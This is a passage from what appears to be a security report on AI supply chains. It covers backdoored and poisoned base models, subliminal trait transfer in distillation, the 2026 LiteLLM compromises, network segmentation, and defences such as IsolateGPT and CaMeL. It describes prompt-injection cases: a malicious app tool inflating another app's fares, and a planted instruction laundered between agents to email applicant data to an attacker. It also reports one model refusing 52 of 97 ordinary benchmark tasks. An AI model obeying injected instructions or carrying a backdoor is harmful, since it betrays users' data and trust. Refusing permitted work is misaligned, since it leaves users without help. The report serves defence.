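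One compromised base model could affect many others. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and linked them into family trees, which connect each adapted model to its parent. The trees varied widely in size and shape, and some were sprawling. Alibaba said in April 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 models from its Qwen family. Qwen is a series of separate models with different weights, so a backdoor in one would reach only the models derived from it.

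The researchers also found that related models resemble each other, and that two models with the same parent tend to be more alike than a parent and its child. They compared metadata such as licences, languages and descriptions, so their results do not show how often a flaw in the weights is inherited. The family trees are also incomplete because they rely on developers to declare which models they started from. Cesarano and Monperrus add that current provenance formats cannot properly represent a model with several parents from different organisations.

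A flaw in a base model spreads to the models built from it more easily than a repair does. When a package maintainer publishes a fixed version, dependent systems can install it in place of the bad one. But when a developer replaces a tampered base model, the models already fine-tuned from it stay unchanged. The maker of each has to learn of the problem, obtain the clean base and repeat the fine-tuning, and many will have moved on to other projects.

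### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In distillation, the student model never receives the teacher's weights, and the developer can inspect all its training data. This makes distillation seem the safest way to derive one model from another. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) tested whether a trait could pass from teacher to student through training data unrelated to that trait.

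In one experiment, researchers told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers that consisted of numbers in a permitted format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of them. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the fine-tuning data contained only numbers.

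The effect also occurred with a harmful trait. The team had a teacher produce number lists after fine-tuning on insecure code had made it broadly malicious, then removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining lists gave harmful or hostile answers to about 10% of neutral questions, compared with under 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

The trait generally passed from teacher to student only when the two shared a base model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, but they appear to have started from the same initial weights. If the number lists had contained a hidden message about owls, any capable student should have been able to pick it up, whatever its base model, so the signal is probably a pattern specific to the weights.

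A theorem in *Subliminal Learning* explains why a shared starting point matters. Giving the teacher a trait shifts its weights slightly, which slightly changes its answers on every subject, including numbers. When a student with the same starting weights is trained to imitate those answers, its weights have to shift in a related way, which brings it closer to the teacher in other respects too. A model with different starting weights needs different changes to imitate the same answers. The proof covers only one very small training step, but the experiments suggest that the effect continues over a full run.

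These experiments tested traits that a teacher has all the time, so they do not show whether a backdoor with a rare trigger would also pass through unrelated data. The requirement that teacher and student share a base model applies only to this hidden route. If the teacher's answers openly recommend one company's products, a student built on any base model can learn to do the same.

A base model can therefore affect the booking company's assistant in two ways. The fine-tuned assistant inherits the base model's weights. If the company's engineers generate training examples with another model from the same family, which is more likely when the family is large, the assistant can also pick up traits that no filter on those examples would reveal.

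### From download to harm

All these figures describe what a compromise could reach. The number of organisations that suffer real damage is usually much smaller, because an attack on a package has to pass through several steps:

1. A computer downloads the bad version.
2. Somebody, or an automated process, installs it.
3. The malicious code runs.
4. The code finds credentials and sends them to the attacker.
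5. The attacker uses a credential while it still works.
6. That access leads to theft, sabotage or another compromise.

Reports often present a count from an early step of an attack, such as downloads, as the number of victims. Downloads are an especially imprecise measure. An automated build may download the same package hundreds of times for one company, while a company that keeps its own copy can install it on hundreds of machines after a single download.

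The SolarWinds attack shows that a compromise can expose far more customers than the attackers go on to break into. In 2020, attackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, a program for monitoring networks. SolarWinds told investors that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed an affected version. In May 2021 it estimated that the attackers had broken into fewer than 100 of them. By then the White House had counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies as compromised. Either count is well under 1% of 18,000.

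Part of that narrowing was accidental, because some customers had downloaded the update without installing it and others ran Orion on servers with no internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the attackers. Most of it was deliberate. The backdoor lay dormant for up to two weeks and then reported which network it was on, and the attackers chose the few targets worth a human operator's time. They ignored the backdoor on the other networks or switched it off, which also made discovery less likely. The low figure reflects what these spies wanted, and criminals with the same access to 18,000 networks might have done far more damage.

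### Counting the LiteLLM victims

TeamPCP, the group behind the March 2026 LiteLLM release, stole credentials first and chose what to exploit afterwards. Its code collected credentials and sent them off automatically wherever it ran. The published figures cover different steps and are not equally reliable.

| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Over 119,000 | PyPI's records for the full 2 hours 32 minutes |
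| Installation and execution | About 23,000 | FutureSearch's estimate for the first 46 minutes, version 1.82.8 only |
| Captured files | 103 organisations | Subtraction from SOCRadar's analysis, not confirmed victims of LiteLLM |
| Intrusion and theft of data | Mercor | The company's own disclosure |

The estimate of 23,000 executions comes from download records, in which FutureSearch counted 23,142 downloads of version 1.82.8 by pip, the standard Python installer. FutureSearch treats each download as a computer that ran the malware, because installing a package with pip itself starts Python. The true number of computers would be lower if some downloaded the package more than once. The count also excludes other installers, the earlier bad version and all downloads after the first 46 minutes. According to LiteLLM, the bad release did not affect people who ran its official container image,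 which used fixed versions of its dependencies.

TeamPCP claimed to have taken data from hundreds of thousands of devices, according to Slashdot's *Popular LiteLLM PyPI Package Backdoored To Steal Credentials, Auth Tokens*. That claim is hard to reconcile with 119,000 downloads, many of them probably repeats, unless the group also counted machines it had reached through the Trivy scanner. The Next Web mentions 500,000 potentially exposed credentials but gives no source for the number.

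A much larger count of organisations appeared in August 2026. The security company CloudSEK had obtained roughly 434,000 files that it believed the attackers had captured, and linked them to more than 2,500 organisations. Neither figure is a count of victims, as The Hacker News explained that month. SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* was therefore misleading in reporting that the attack had affected all of these organisations and over 430,000 build pipelines.

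Most of the exposure also predated the LiteLLM release. SOCRadar found that 2,085 of the 2,188 organisations in the stolen data, or 95%, first appeared there before 24 March, the day the malicious versions reached PyPI. The earliest record is from 19 March, eighteen minutes after the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. Two days after its first story, SecurityWeek published another that attributed the compromise to Trivy.

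That leaves 103 organisations that first appeared on 24 March. This suggests that Trivy accounted for far more of the exposure in this dataset than LiteLLM did, but 103 is not a count of LiteLLM victims. Some of these organisations may have been exposed through Trivy that day, and some of the other 2,085 may have installed LiteLLM after Trivy had already exposed them. The files also came mainly from build pipelines, so they may poorly represent developers' laptops and live servers, where LiteLLM often runs.

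In *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations*, Kurmi (2026) nevertheless places LiteLLM at the centre of the campaign, partly because 157 of the organisations had exposed OpenAI keys. Those keys show that companies build AI products on ordinary pipelines, but they don't show which package exposed them, because any scanner running in such a pipeline could have read them. Kurmi works for StepSecurity, which sells protection for build pipelines, and SOCRadar sells monitoring for leaked credentials, so both have a commercial interest in large numbers.

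### Stolen credentials and used ones

Stolen credentials are not always usable. Kurmi's list includes temporary GitHub tokens from 131 organisations, which normally expire when the build job ends. It also includes cloud keys from 320 organisations, which can work for years if nobody replaces them. The number of secrets per organisation is also a weak guide to the danger. SOCRadar found one entry with 3,459 secrets in only six files, and warns that a single file listing everything in a machine's environment can produce such a total.

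SOCRadar rates 56% of its matches as high confidence, but the rating covers only whose systems a file came from, not whether anyone used the credentials inside. There are a few confirmed cases of use. The European Union's cybersecurity service concluded with high confidence that attackers had entered a European Commission cloud account through the Trivy stage of the campaign and taken about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. The security company Sophos confirmed at least one ransomware attack that used credentials from TeamPCP. SOCRadar, which reports both cases, also saw a broker on Telegram offering more than 150 gigabytes of the campaign's data, so further use was possible months after the packages were gone.

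Vectra AI gives two reasons why organisations may still be at risk. Replacing credentials one at a time may fail if the intruder keeps an account that can read the new ones, which is close to what happened at Trivy's maker in March. Another security company, Hudson Rock, traced 118,829 captured files to named domains but could not identify the owners of many others that contain highly sensitive secrets, so nobody can warn those owners directly. The published lists may therefore overstate how many organisations suffered harm and miss some whose credentials are in circulation.

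Later attacks by the same group do not show that it used the March credentials. Hackread reported in May 2026 that TeamPCP had stolen 3,800 internal repositories from GitHub through a malicious code editor extension. An investigator would need to find the credential that connected this theft to LiteLLM or Trivy before counting it as onward spread from either.

### Mercor

The best-documented victim of the LiteLLM release is Mercor, a company that hires specialists to produce and judge training data for AI models. In *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*, Hartman (2026) called Mercor's statement the first confirmed disclosure by a victim. The same bulletin mentions an investigation at the data company Databricks, but no confirmed breach. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. However, Mercor had no way to count the others, and no public data at the time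 showed how many had lost credentials through LiteLLM.

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to affected specialists, states that the malware gave an intruder access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder downloaded personal data. The case therefore covers every step from installation to harm. The notice describes LiteLLM as a code scanning tool, which fits Trivy better, but Mercor's other statements also name LiteLLM as the cause. By Mercor's dates, the intruder had up to six days of access, although the company says it detected and blocked the activity quickly. PyPI had removed the bad versions from circulation in under three hours.

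How much data the intruder took is less clear. The criminal group Lapsus$ claimed to have the data. The Record reported the claimed amount as hundreds of gigabytes, while SecurityWeek reported four terabytes around the same time. Both figures come from criminals with a reason to exaggerate. After its investigation, Mercor (2026) said the breach had affected sensitive information about "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million specialists, and that it had found no evidence of fraudulent use. It did not publish a number, and even one per cent of its specialists would be about 50,000 people.

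By late April, contractors had filed at least seven class-action lawsuits against Mercor. They alleged that the breach had exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers, according to *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026). Mercor's later notice does not confirm these allegations in general.

The breach also affected Mercor's customers, which included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Fortune cited unconfirmed reports that it might have exposed some customers' datasets and details of secret AI projects. The Next Web reported that Meta froze its AI data work. Mercor later said that the effect on customer information had been very limited because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. It also said that all the leading AI laboratories had since increased their business with it. If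 Mercor's account is right, those separate platforms kept most of the customers' data out of the intruder's reach, even though their shared supplier had installed the malicious package.

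## Separating networks, credentials and tools

Many of Mercor's customers used separate platforms, which is one form of segmentation. A company can build the same kind of barrier at several layers of its own systems. The table shows what each layer would restrict for the booking assistant and what it would leave open.

| Layer | What it restricts | What a malicious package can still do | What a malicious model file can still do |
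|---|---|---|---|
| Network rules | Which machines can exchange messages | Use any permitted connection, such as the one to the booking database | Run hidden code with the same connections as the server that loads it |
| Separate accounts and narrow credentials | What each program can do on other systems | Anything its host program's credential allows | Steal that credential through hidden code, or make the assistant misuse its tools |
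| Sandboxes | Which files, memory and connections a program can use | Return false results to the program that called it | Produce tampered answers that leave the sandbox as ordinary output |
| Separate building, training and serving | Which files and secrets are present at each stage | Tamper with whatever its stage hands to the next | Carry a backdoor from training into serving |

None of the four layers removes a backdoor from the weights. A backdoored assistant can still send customers tampered answers, because the company has to let it reply to them.

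### The arithmetic of segments

Suppose that a company has N systems, that a compromise starts in one of them at random, and that it takes the whole of that system's segment and nothing else. A segment of s systems contains the starting point with probability s/N, and the company then loses s systems. That segment contributes s²/N to the average, and adding up all the segments gives

expected number affected = (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²) / N

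| Division of 100 systems | Calculation | Expected number affected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100² / 100 | 100 |
| Ten segments of 10 | 10 × 10² / 100 | 10 |
| One segment of 55 and nine of 5 | (55² + 9 × 5²) / 100 | 32.5 |
| Ten segments of 10, with leaks | 10 + 9 × 0.05 × 10 | 14.5 |
| Any division, same bad component in every system | | 100 |

Large segments contribute most to the sum because they are more likely to contain the starting point and their compromise does more damage. Both networks have ten segments, but the uneven one has more than three times the expected damage. Splitting its 55-machine segment into segments of 27 and 28 would lower the expected damage from 32.5 to 17.4. Breaking all nine small segments into single machines would take far more work and lower it only to 30.7.

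In the row with leaks, each of the nine other segments has a 5% chance of also being compromised, perhaps through a forgotten firewall rule or a reused password. If that chance were 20%, the total would be 28. With equal segments, barriers that fail 20% of the time lose 20% of their benefit, so imperfect segmentation is still worth having against an attack that starts in one place.

If every system installs the same compromised component, the attack starts in all of them at once, and separating them does not lower the previous section's figure of 100. Separation can still protect systems that do not use the component. If the compromised package runs only in the assistants, for example, the attacker may be unable to reach a payment database on another network.

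### Network rules

A firewall between two networks blocks any message its rules do not permit. Microsegmentation puts a software firewall on each server and gives every application its own rules, so a database might accept queries from one application server and refuse everything else.

Official guidance favours this approach. Dube (2026), in *How segmented is my network?*, reviews the main frameworks, including SP 800-207, the 2020 guidance on "zero trust" from the US standards agency NIST. SP 800-207 treats segmentation as a core principle and calls for tight, continuously verified control of access between resources. In July 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added guidance on microsegmentation, which advises organisations to work in phases and map dependencies before writing rules. Dube complains that the frameworks he reviews describe segmentation qualitatively and leave experts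 to judge how well a network is divided.

*Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy* (Basta, Ikram and colleagues, 2021) gives some of the most detailed figures. The researchers used the firewall rules of a university and a life-care organisation to calculate what an attacker could reach with and without microsegmentation. They assumed that the networks without microsegmentation had no internal restrictions.

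| | University | Life-care organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 300 | 238 |
| Permitted connections, undivided | 90,000 | 56,644 |
| Permitted connections, segmented | 4,045 | 3,007 |
| Fall in direct connections | 95.5% | 94.7% |
| Fall in pairs connected by any number of steps | 5.6% | 27.3% |

The last two rows differ so much because an attacker can move through intermediate machines. After segmentation, the average university machine could directly contact only about 13 others, but some of those ran management services, such as backup and the staff directory, which connect to much of the network. An attacker who could exploit every permitted connection would still reach about 283 of the 300 machines from a typical starting point, usually in two or three steps, so in terms of the formula the university was still close to one large segment.

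The extra steps help because each may require another working exploit and gives defenders another chance to notice the attack. For the university, Basta and colleagues also combined the rules with a scan for known software flaws. The number of shortest attack paths fell from 1.6 million to 3,455, but the easiest attack still took two steps, and the estimated risk to individual machines fell by only 20% on average. Their headline improvement of 60% to 90% is therefore a better measure of exposure than of the chance of a successful attack.

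One member of that team worked for ditno, which sells microsegmentation. Tyagi and Murugesan both work for another vendor, ColorTokens. Their paper, *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025), estimates how easily an attacker could abuse each connection, follows chains of connections up to a fixed number of steps, and averages the chance of success over all pairs of machines to give a score. In snapshots of company networks, removing the most easily abused connections lowered the score most. Vendor employees therefore produced or helped produce both sets of figures from real organisations, and both sets were calculated rather than observed in an attack.

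Independent tests are smaller. In *Network Segmentation Security with the Implementation of Threats*, Bredesen and Mujeye (2025) used university funding to simulate an attack on a flat network and a segmented one. According to Dube, firewalls between zones reduced successful lateral movement, but the experiment treated segmentation as either present or absent, so a company can't use it to decide how many divisions are enough.

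When malicious code arrives in a package, rules for outgoing traffic matter as much as rules for traffic between machines. Restricting a server to a short list of model providers would have stopped the malicious LiteLLM release of March 2026 from sending out the credentials it stole, although the malware would still have run and read them. An attacker who expected such a list could try to send the data through one of the permitted services.

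### Accounts and credentials

Networks with no connection between them can still share a weakness if they all accept logins from the same identity service. An attacker who steals that service's signing key can create valid credentials for every network. Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, therefore distinguish which machines can communicate from whose credentials they trust. They call a group of services that rely on the same issuer a trust domain.

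The damage from a compromise also depends on how credentials pass between services. Suppose an issuer supplies credentials directly to three services, and the issuer and each service have a 1% chance of being compromised. Each service is exposed if the attacker compromises either the issuer or the service itself, which has a chance of about 2%, so the expected number of exposed services is about 0.06. If the issuer supplies only the first service, which supplies the second, which supplies the third, the chances are about 2%, 3% and 4%. The expected number of exposed services is then about 0.09, which is 50% higher even though the network hasn't changed.

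Taipale and Lainio, who work at the Finnish financial group OP, wrote a program that chooses trust domains and credential chains together while keeping delay under a limit. They tested different numbers of domains on a recorded pattern of calls between services. With up to six domains, the expected impact of a compromise was as much as 36% lower than with one. They had to invent the probabilities of compromise, and they left supply-chain attacks out of their model, so the result applies to stolen credentials in general, regardless of how they were stolen.

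Giving one person several accounts, each for different machines, limits what a thief can do with one stolen account. *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019) modelled this for a network of users and machines. Segmenting 15% of the links between users and machines, starting with the most connected machines, cut the reachable part of the network to nearly a third of its initial size. The strategies that reduced reach most also required the most new accounts, and users may resist having to manage so many.

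Narrow scope is easier to enforce for programs than for people, because programs can handle many separate credentials without inconvenience. LiteLLM's security scanner, for example, needed none of the publishing tokens in its environment. The booking assistant needs access to bookings, though, and a malicious package inside it can use whatever access the assistant has. If the assistant's key can read any booking, the package can copy them all. If the company issues a new key for each conversation, valid for a few minutes and only for that customer's bookings, the package can steal only from customers who write in before somebody discovers it.

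### Sandboxes for programs and libraries

Python packages share the memory, files and credentials of the program that imports them, so a package that only formats dates can read the key to the program's database. A sandbox removes some of that access. For example, the operating system can run a program without a network connection and give it access to only one folder. Opening an old pickle model in such a sandbox gives much the same protection as opening it on an isolated machine.

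Developers can also sandbox single libraries inside a larger program. In 2020, Narayan and colleagues published RLBox, a framework for confining the libraries that the Firefox browser uses for jobs such as decoding images. The browser must check each value a confined library returns before relying on it. The researchers measured only a minor effect on page load times, and Mozilla has shipped the technique in Firefox since then. An attacker who controls a confined image library could still make it return the wrong picture.

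A 2025 review by Lefeuvre and colleagues found that software compartmentalisation was still not mainstream practice and that the systems using it relied largely on manual methods. Cesarano and Monperrus counted 11,508 transitive packages beneath their AI stack, which is too many to divide by hand. A more realistic plan is to confine the few components that read files from untrusted sources, such as model loaders and document converters.

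A sandbox also cannot distinguish proper from improper use of the access it allows. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of an agent that needs to send email. If the sandbox permits email, it also permits email containing confidential data.

### Separate environments for building, training and serving

Building, training and serving an AI system require different access. The build stage needs source code and, at the very end, permission to publish. Training needs data and a place to write weights, but not customers' payment details. Serving needs customers' messages and a read-only copy of the weights. A company that runs each stage on separate machines with separate accounts can limit each stage to the access it needs.

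With this arrangement, a malicious package in the training environment cannot read the booking database. But it can alter the weights, and the company will then carry the altered weights into serving itself. Likewise, a bad build tool can change a program just before the pipeline signs it. The barrier between stages has a gap by design, because each stage exists to hand something to the next, and the available checks on that handover are much better for code than for weights. (Separate training machines also do not make the data separate. Dividing the data itself among several models is another technique.)

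People can accidentally reconnect the stages by giving an administrator a token that works in all of them. Anyone who steals the token can access every stage, which is how an attacker got past LiteLLM's new separation in October 2026.

### Giving each app its own space

An agent's tools usually share one conversation. The model reads every tool's description and every result as part of the same text, so a malicious tool can include instructions about the others. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with two fictional ride-hailing apps. One app included an instruction to add $10 to any fare from the other app, and the model followed it.

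Their remedy, also called IsolateGPT, runs each app in a separate process with its own instance of a language model and its own memory. A trusted hub connects them:

1. The hub reads the user's request, chooses an app and passes it the data it needs, with the user's permission.
2. The app's model plans and carries out the task without seeing the instructions of other apps.
3. If the task requires a second app, the first sends the hub a request in a fixed format. Ordinary code handles these messages, so instructions hidden in the text cannot redirect them.
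4. The hub compares the request with its own plan for the task, warns the user if the request is unexpected, and forwards it only if the user agrees.

Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks in which one app tried to control another or steal data. They tested IsolateGPT and a similar system without isolation, both using GPT-4. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. With isolation, 7.6% reached the point where the system asked the user for permission, and every request came with a warning. Heeding the warnings would stop all of these attacks, but a user who clicks "allow" out of habit could let them through.

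The isolated system completed as many benchmark tasks as the non-isolated one. It completed all the tasks that used one app or several independent apps, and 95% of those in which apps had to work together. About three-quarters of requests took less than 30% longer. Isolation raised the average time from 32 to 39 seconds for tasks that used a single app, and from 58 to 127 seconds for tasks that used more than ten. On a sample of the requests, the model calls cost 1.85 times as much. The times would be shorter with current models, but the extra planning steps would remain.

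IsolateGPT does not cover attacks that stay inside one app, so a compromised email app can still misuse the email it handles. Wu and colleagues also assume that the language model is sound. If every app runs its own copy of the same backdoored weights, they all share the same flaw even when the isolation between them holds, as with the twelve national assistants. The design lets each app use a different model, which could reduce that risk.

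### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates instructions from data to defend against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an agent will read. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the design, which uses two language models and an interpreter, the program that carries out the agent's plan.

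The first model, the planner, receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but none of the data. It writes a short Python program that fixes which tools the agent may call and under what conditions. The second model processes the untrusted data, for example to summarise an email, but has no tools. The interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from. It can also apply security policies, such as blocking the transfer of private data to anyone without permission to read it. If an email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox, it may distort the second model's summary, but the program has no step that forwards the inbox.

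This design would also weaken some supply-chain attacks. A backdoor whose trigger sits in a web page could not affect the planner, because the planner never reads the page. But three of the routes in earlier sections lead to the trusted side of the barrier:

- The planner reads tool descriptions. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, warn that a maliciously written description can steer a model, so a bad add-on can influence the plan as soon as somebody installs it.
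- A backdoor in the planner's own weights may respond to something in the user's request, such as the company name that served as a trigger in the experiments of Hu and colleagues. The planner could then write the malicious step into the program, and only a policy in the interpreter could stop it.
- A malicious package in the same process as the interpreter does not have to follow the interpreter's rules.

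Tallam and Miller, of the security company SentinelAI, add that CaMeL treats whatever the user types as trusted, including text that someone has tricked the user into pasting. They also describe indirect leaks. For example, if a program reads a secret number and fetches a web page that many times, the page's owner can learn the number by counting visits.

CaMeL's protection reduces the share of tasks an agent completes. Tallam and Miller report a 67% completion rate on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted attacks. The later version of the original paper gives 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Most failures occur because the agent has to plan in advance. An ordinary agent can open a file, discover that it needs a second one and open that too, but a CaMeL agent can take only the steps its program provided for.

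### When one agent instructs another

In many current systems, one agent divides up the work and others each handle a few tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether such a system is safe if every agent uses CaMeL, and found that it is not.

In one example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. A coordinating agent gets the records from a database agent, has them summarised and has a notification agent send the result. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database to email the records to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator both treat the records as data, so the instruction does not change their plans. But the coordinator then pastes the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose planner treats the whole message as a user request and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

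The team calls this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it crosses from one agent to another. They also prove that in any system with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data influence an agent's plan, provided the agents are flexible enough to pass one tool's result to another.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each message between agents one compartment for instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and another for data, which the planner can pass to tools but not read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The tests covered five models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attack cases for each model and setting.

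| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL in each agent | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Ordinary tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
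| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL with any model. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, possibly because the benchmark looks like a security test, and its task figures leave out the refused tasks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss in performance from multi-CaMeL as modest for the strongest models. That is true of Fable 5 in this table, but GPT-5.5 lost more than 20 percentage points, and Fable 5 lost about as many on a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks. GPT-5.5 had also resisted every attack without any defence, so in this test it lost performance for no measured gain in security. However, the planted attacks were fixed in advance, and a structural barrier is most useful against attacks that no benchmark yet includes. In a large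 public competition that the team cites, attackers who could adapt their methods had some success against every frontier model tested.

The multi-CaMeL team ran all its tests without security policies, so they do not show how well the system prevents leaks through steps that the plan already allows. Untrusted data can still determine which of the planned branches an agent follows. Garby and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes labels a value that depends on untrusted data as trusted, and multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw. The guarantee covers only agents arranged in a tree, where each takes orders from one other agent, and not agents that exchange messages freely.

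### The gateway that collects the keys

An AI gateway can undo much of this separation. Suppose a company runs ten groups of assistants on separate networks, each with its own key for a model provider. An attacker who breaks into one group gets only that group's key. But if the company routes all ten groups through a single gateway that holds every key, an attacker who breaks into the gateway gets all ten keys despite the separate networks.

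LiteLLM, for example, needs a key for every provider it calls. According to *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), it supports more than 100 providers, processes every prompt and response, and can connect to internal tools. Wiz, the cloud security company that published the research, finds LiteLLM in about a third of the cloud environments it has data on. Yang and colleagues point out that a compromised gateway library puts malicious code in the path of every request.

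Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet and found that about 295 (9.6%) accepted the default master key or required no key. A flaw in the part of LiteLLM that connects to tools also let people in with an invalid token. LiteLLM has fixed the flaw, but Wiz has seen attackers exploiting it. An attacker who got in this way could use some of the connected tools, such as a database search, depending on how the company had set them up. The company's network rules would not have prevented this, because they have to let the gateway reach those tools.

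A gateway is still useful because it lets a company set spending limits, keep logs and replace a provider's key in one place. Each assistant needs only a limited key for the gateway instead of the providers' keys, so an attacker who compromises an assistant can steal less. However, an attacker who compromises the gateway can do more damage, because the providers' keys are kept there.

A company can recover some separation by running one gateway per group, with only that group's keys on it. A stolen master key or a badly configured server would then expose only one group's keys. However, the compromised LiteLLM release of March 2026 could still have exposed every group's keys if all the gateways had fetched the latest version that morning.

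### Delay, upkeep and mistakes

Network barriers usually add little delay. *Implementation of Dynamic Microsegmentation for a Multi-Robot Network* (2026) reports no observable slowdown after ColorTokens' product was installed on a small test network of one controller and three robots. Separate trust domains can add more delay, because services have to prove their identity when they call across a boundary. Taipale and Lainio measured this delay for encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The average per call ranged from 0.03 milliseconds on a fast local connection to 15.6 milliseconds on a slow, unreliable one. A request that crosses ten such boundaries on the slow connection would take about 0.16 seconds longer.

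Barriers that need extra calls to a language model are much slower. Tallam and Miller estimate that CaMeL could take more than ten seconds to process ten emails one at a time if each call takes one or two seconds, as was typical of GPT-4. They suggest handling several emails in one call and using ordinary code for data with a fixed format.

Upkeep may be the larger burden. Each of CaMeL's tools needs a policy, and Tallam and Miller expect organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. They propose asking users to confirm only risky actions, because people who see too many prompts start approving them without reading them. Firewall rules are also hard to maintain. As applications change, engineers add exceptions to keep them working, and the rules in force gradually diverge from the documented ones.

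Dube proposes monitoring this drift by picking 97 pairs of machines at random, testing whether each pair can communicate, and counting the share that cannot. For a network of any size, the result will be within 10 percentage points of the true share about 95% of the time. That is precise enough to show that a merger has opened up a network, but far too coarse to find one dangerous exception. If none of the 97 pairs can communicate, Dube calculates that up to 1.5% of all pairs might still be able to, which is about 750,000 pairs in a network of 10,000 machines.

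The measure also counts only direct connections. The university that Basta and colleagues studied would score above 90% after microsegmentation, even though chains of permitted connections still linked 94% of its pairs of machines.

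## How the LiteLLM release of October 2026 got past separation

An attacker can chain permitted steps through credentials, just as through network connections. On 21 October 2026, LiteLLM's release pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. Less than seven months earlier, the company had divided that pipeline into separate parts to prevent a repeat of the March compromise. The attacker got past the divisions by using the account of someone authorized to change them.

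### The pipeline after March

In March, a compromised scanner could read LiteLLM's publishing tokens because every step of the pipeline shared one environment. The notes for LiteLLM's *v1.83.0*, the first release after the attack, describe a week's pause in which the company rebuilt the pipeline from scratch. Dholakia, in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, lists the main changes:

- Tests and security scans run in isolated environments.
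- Validation and release use different repositories, so an attacker who gets into the first is further from the release credentials.
- PyPI releases use trusted publishing instead of a stored token.
- LiteLLM signs its container images, and nobody can move a version's Docker tag to a different image after publication.

Dholakia and Jaff add that the company deleted about 6,000 open branches of its code, which attackers might have abused. By October, LiteLLM had also restricted who could approve changes to the release repository. An authorised engineer had to start each release, and an account that worked only from a physical device in the office had to approve it.

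These measures fit the March attack well. Dholakia and Jaffer wrote in *April Townhall Updates* that the isolated environments were meant to reduce the chance that one compromised step could inherit broad access to the whole pipeline, but the October attack didn't begin in a pipeline step.

### The key that nobody revoked

LiteLLM has published two explanations of how the attacker got in, and the first was wrong. The company first believed that the attacker had found a developer's GitHub token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM deployment exposed to the internet. Early summaries, including *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) on the Korean PyTorch forum, repeat this explanation. On 23 October, LiteLLM (2026) replaced its first explanation with a root-cause report, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, and marked the earlier version as partly inaccurate.

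The corrected account begins on 27 May, when a configuration file containing a master key was committed to a public repository. The key gave access to the company's deployment of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental system for AI agents that propose code changes on GitHub. LiteLLM quickly noticed the mistake, overwrote the commit and noted that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but it never revoked the master key. Overwriting a commit removes it from the branch's visible history, but anyone who has already copied the file still has the key, and GitHub may still serve the old commit at its own address.

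The key still worked 136 days later, on 10 October, when the attacker used it to enter the platform. Revoking it in May would have closed this route. If the platform had accepted connections only from the company's own network, the leaked key alone would not have been enough.

### An experiment with an owner's authority

The agent platform had no role in building releases. It needed a GitHub token only to open pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody reviews before merging. But LiteLLM had given it a token from the account of its GitHub organisation's owner, with that person's full permissions. The attacker extracted the token and gained owner-level access to every repository, including the one for releases.

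Two-factor authentication did not help. GitHub issues this kind of token after the user has passed the second check and, according to LiteLLM, does not repeat the check when someone uses the token for a sensitive action.

LiteLLM could have given the platform a service account (an account for a program instead of a person) that could only propose changes to certain repositories. How much this would have helped depends on the exact permissions. Anyone who can add a branch and edit its workflow files can often run code in the repository's pipeline, and the attacker did this next. GitHub has a separate permission for editing workflow files, which the agents may not have needed. The agents could also have worked in forks, which are separate copies of a repository whose workflows do not normally receive the original's secrets.

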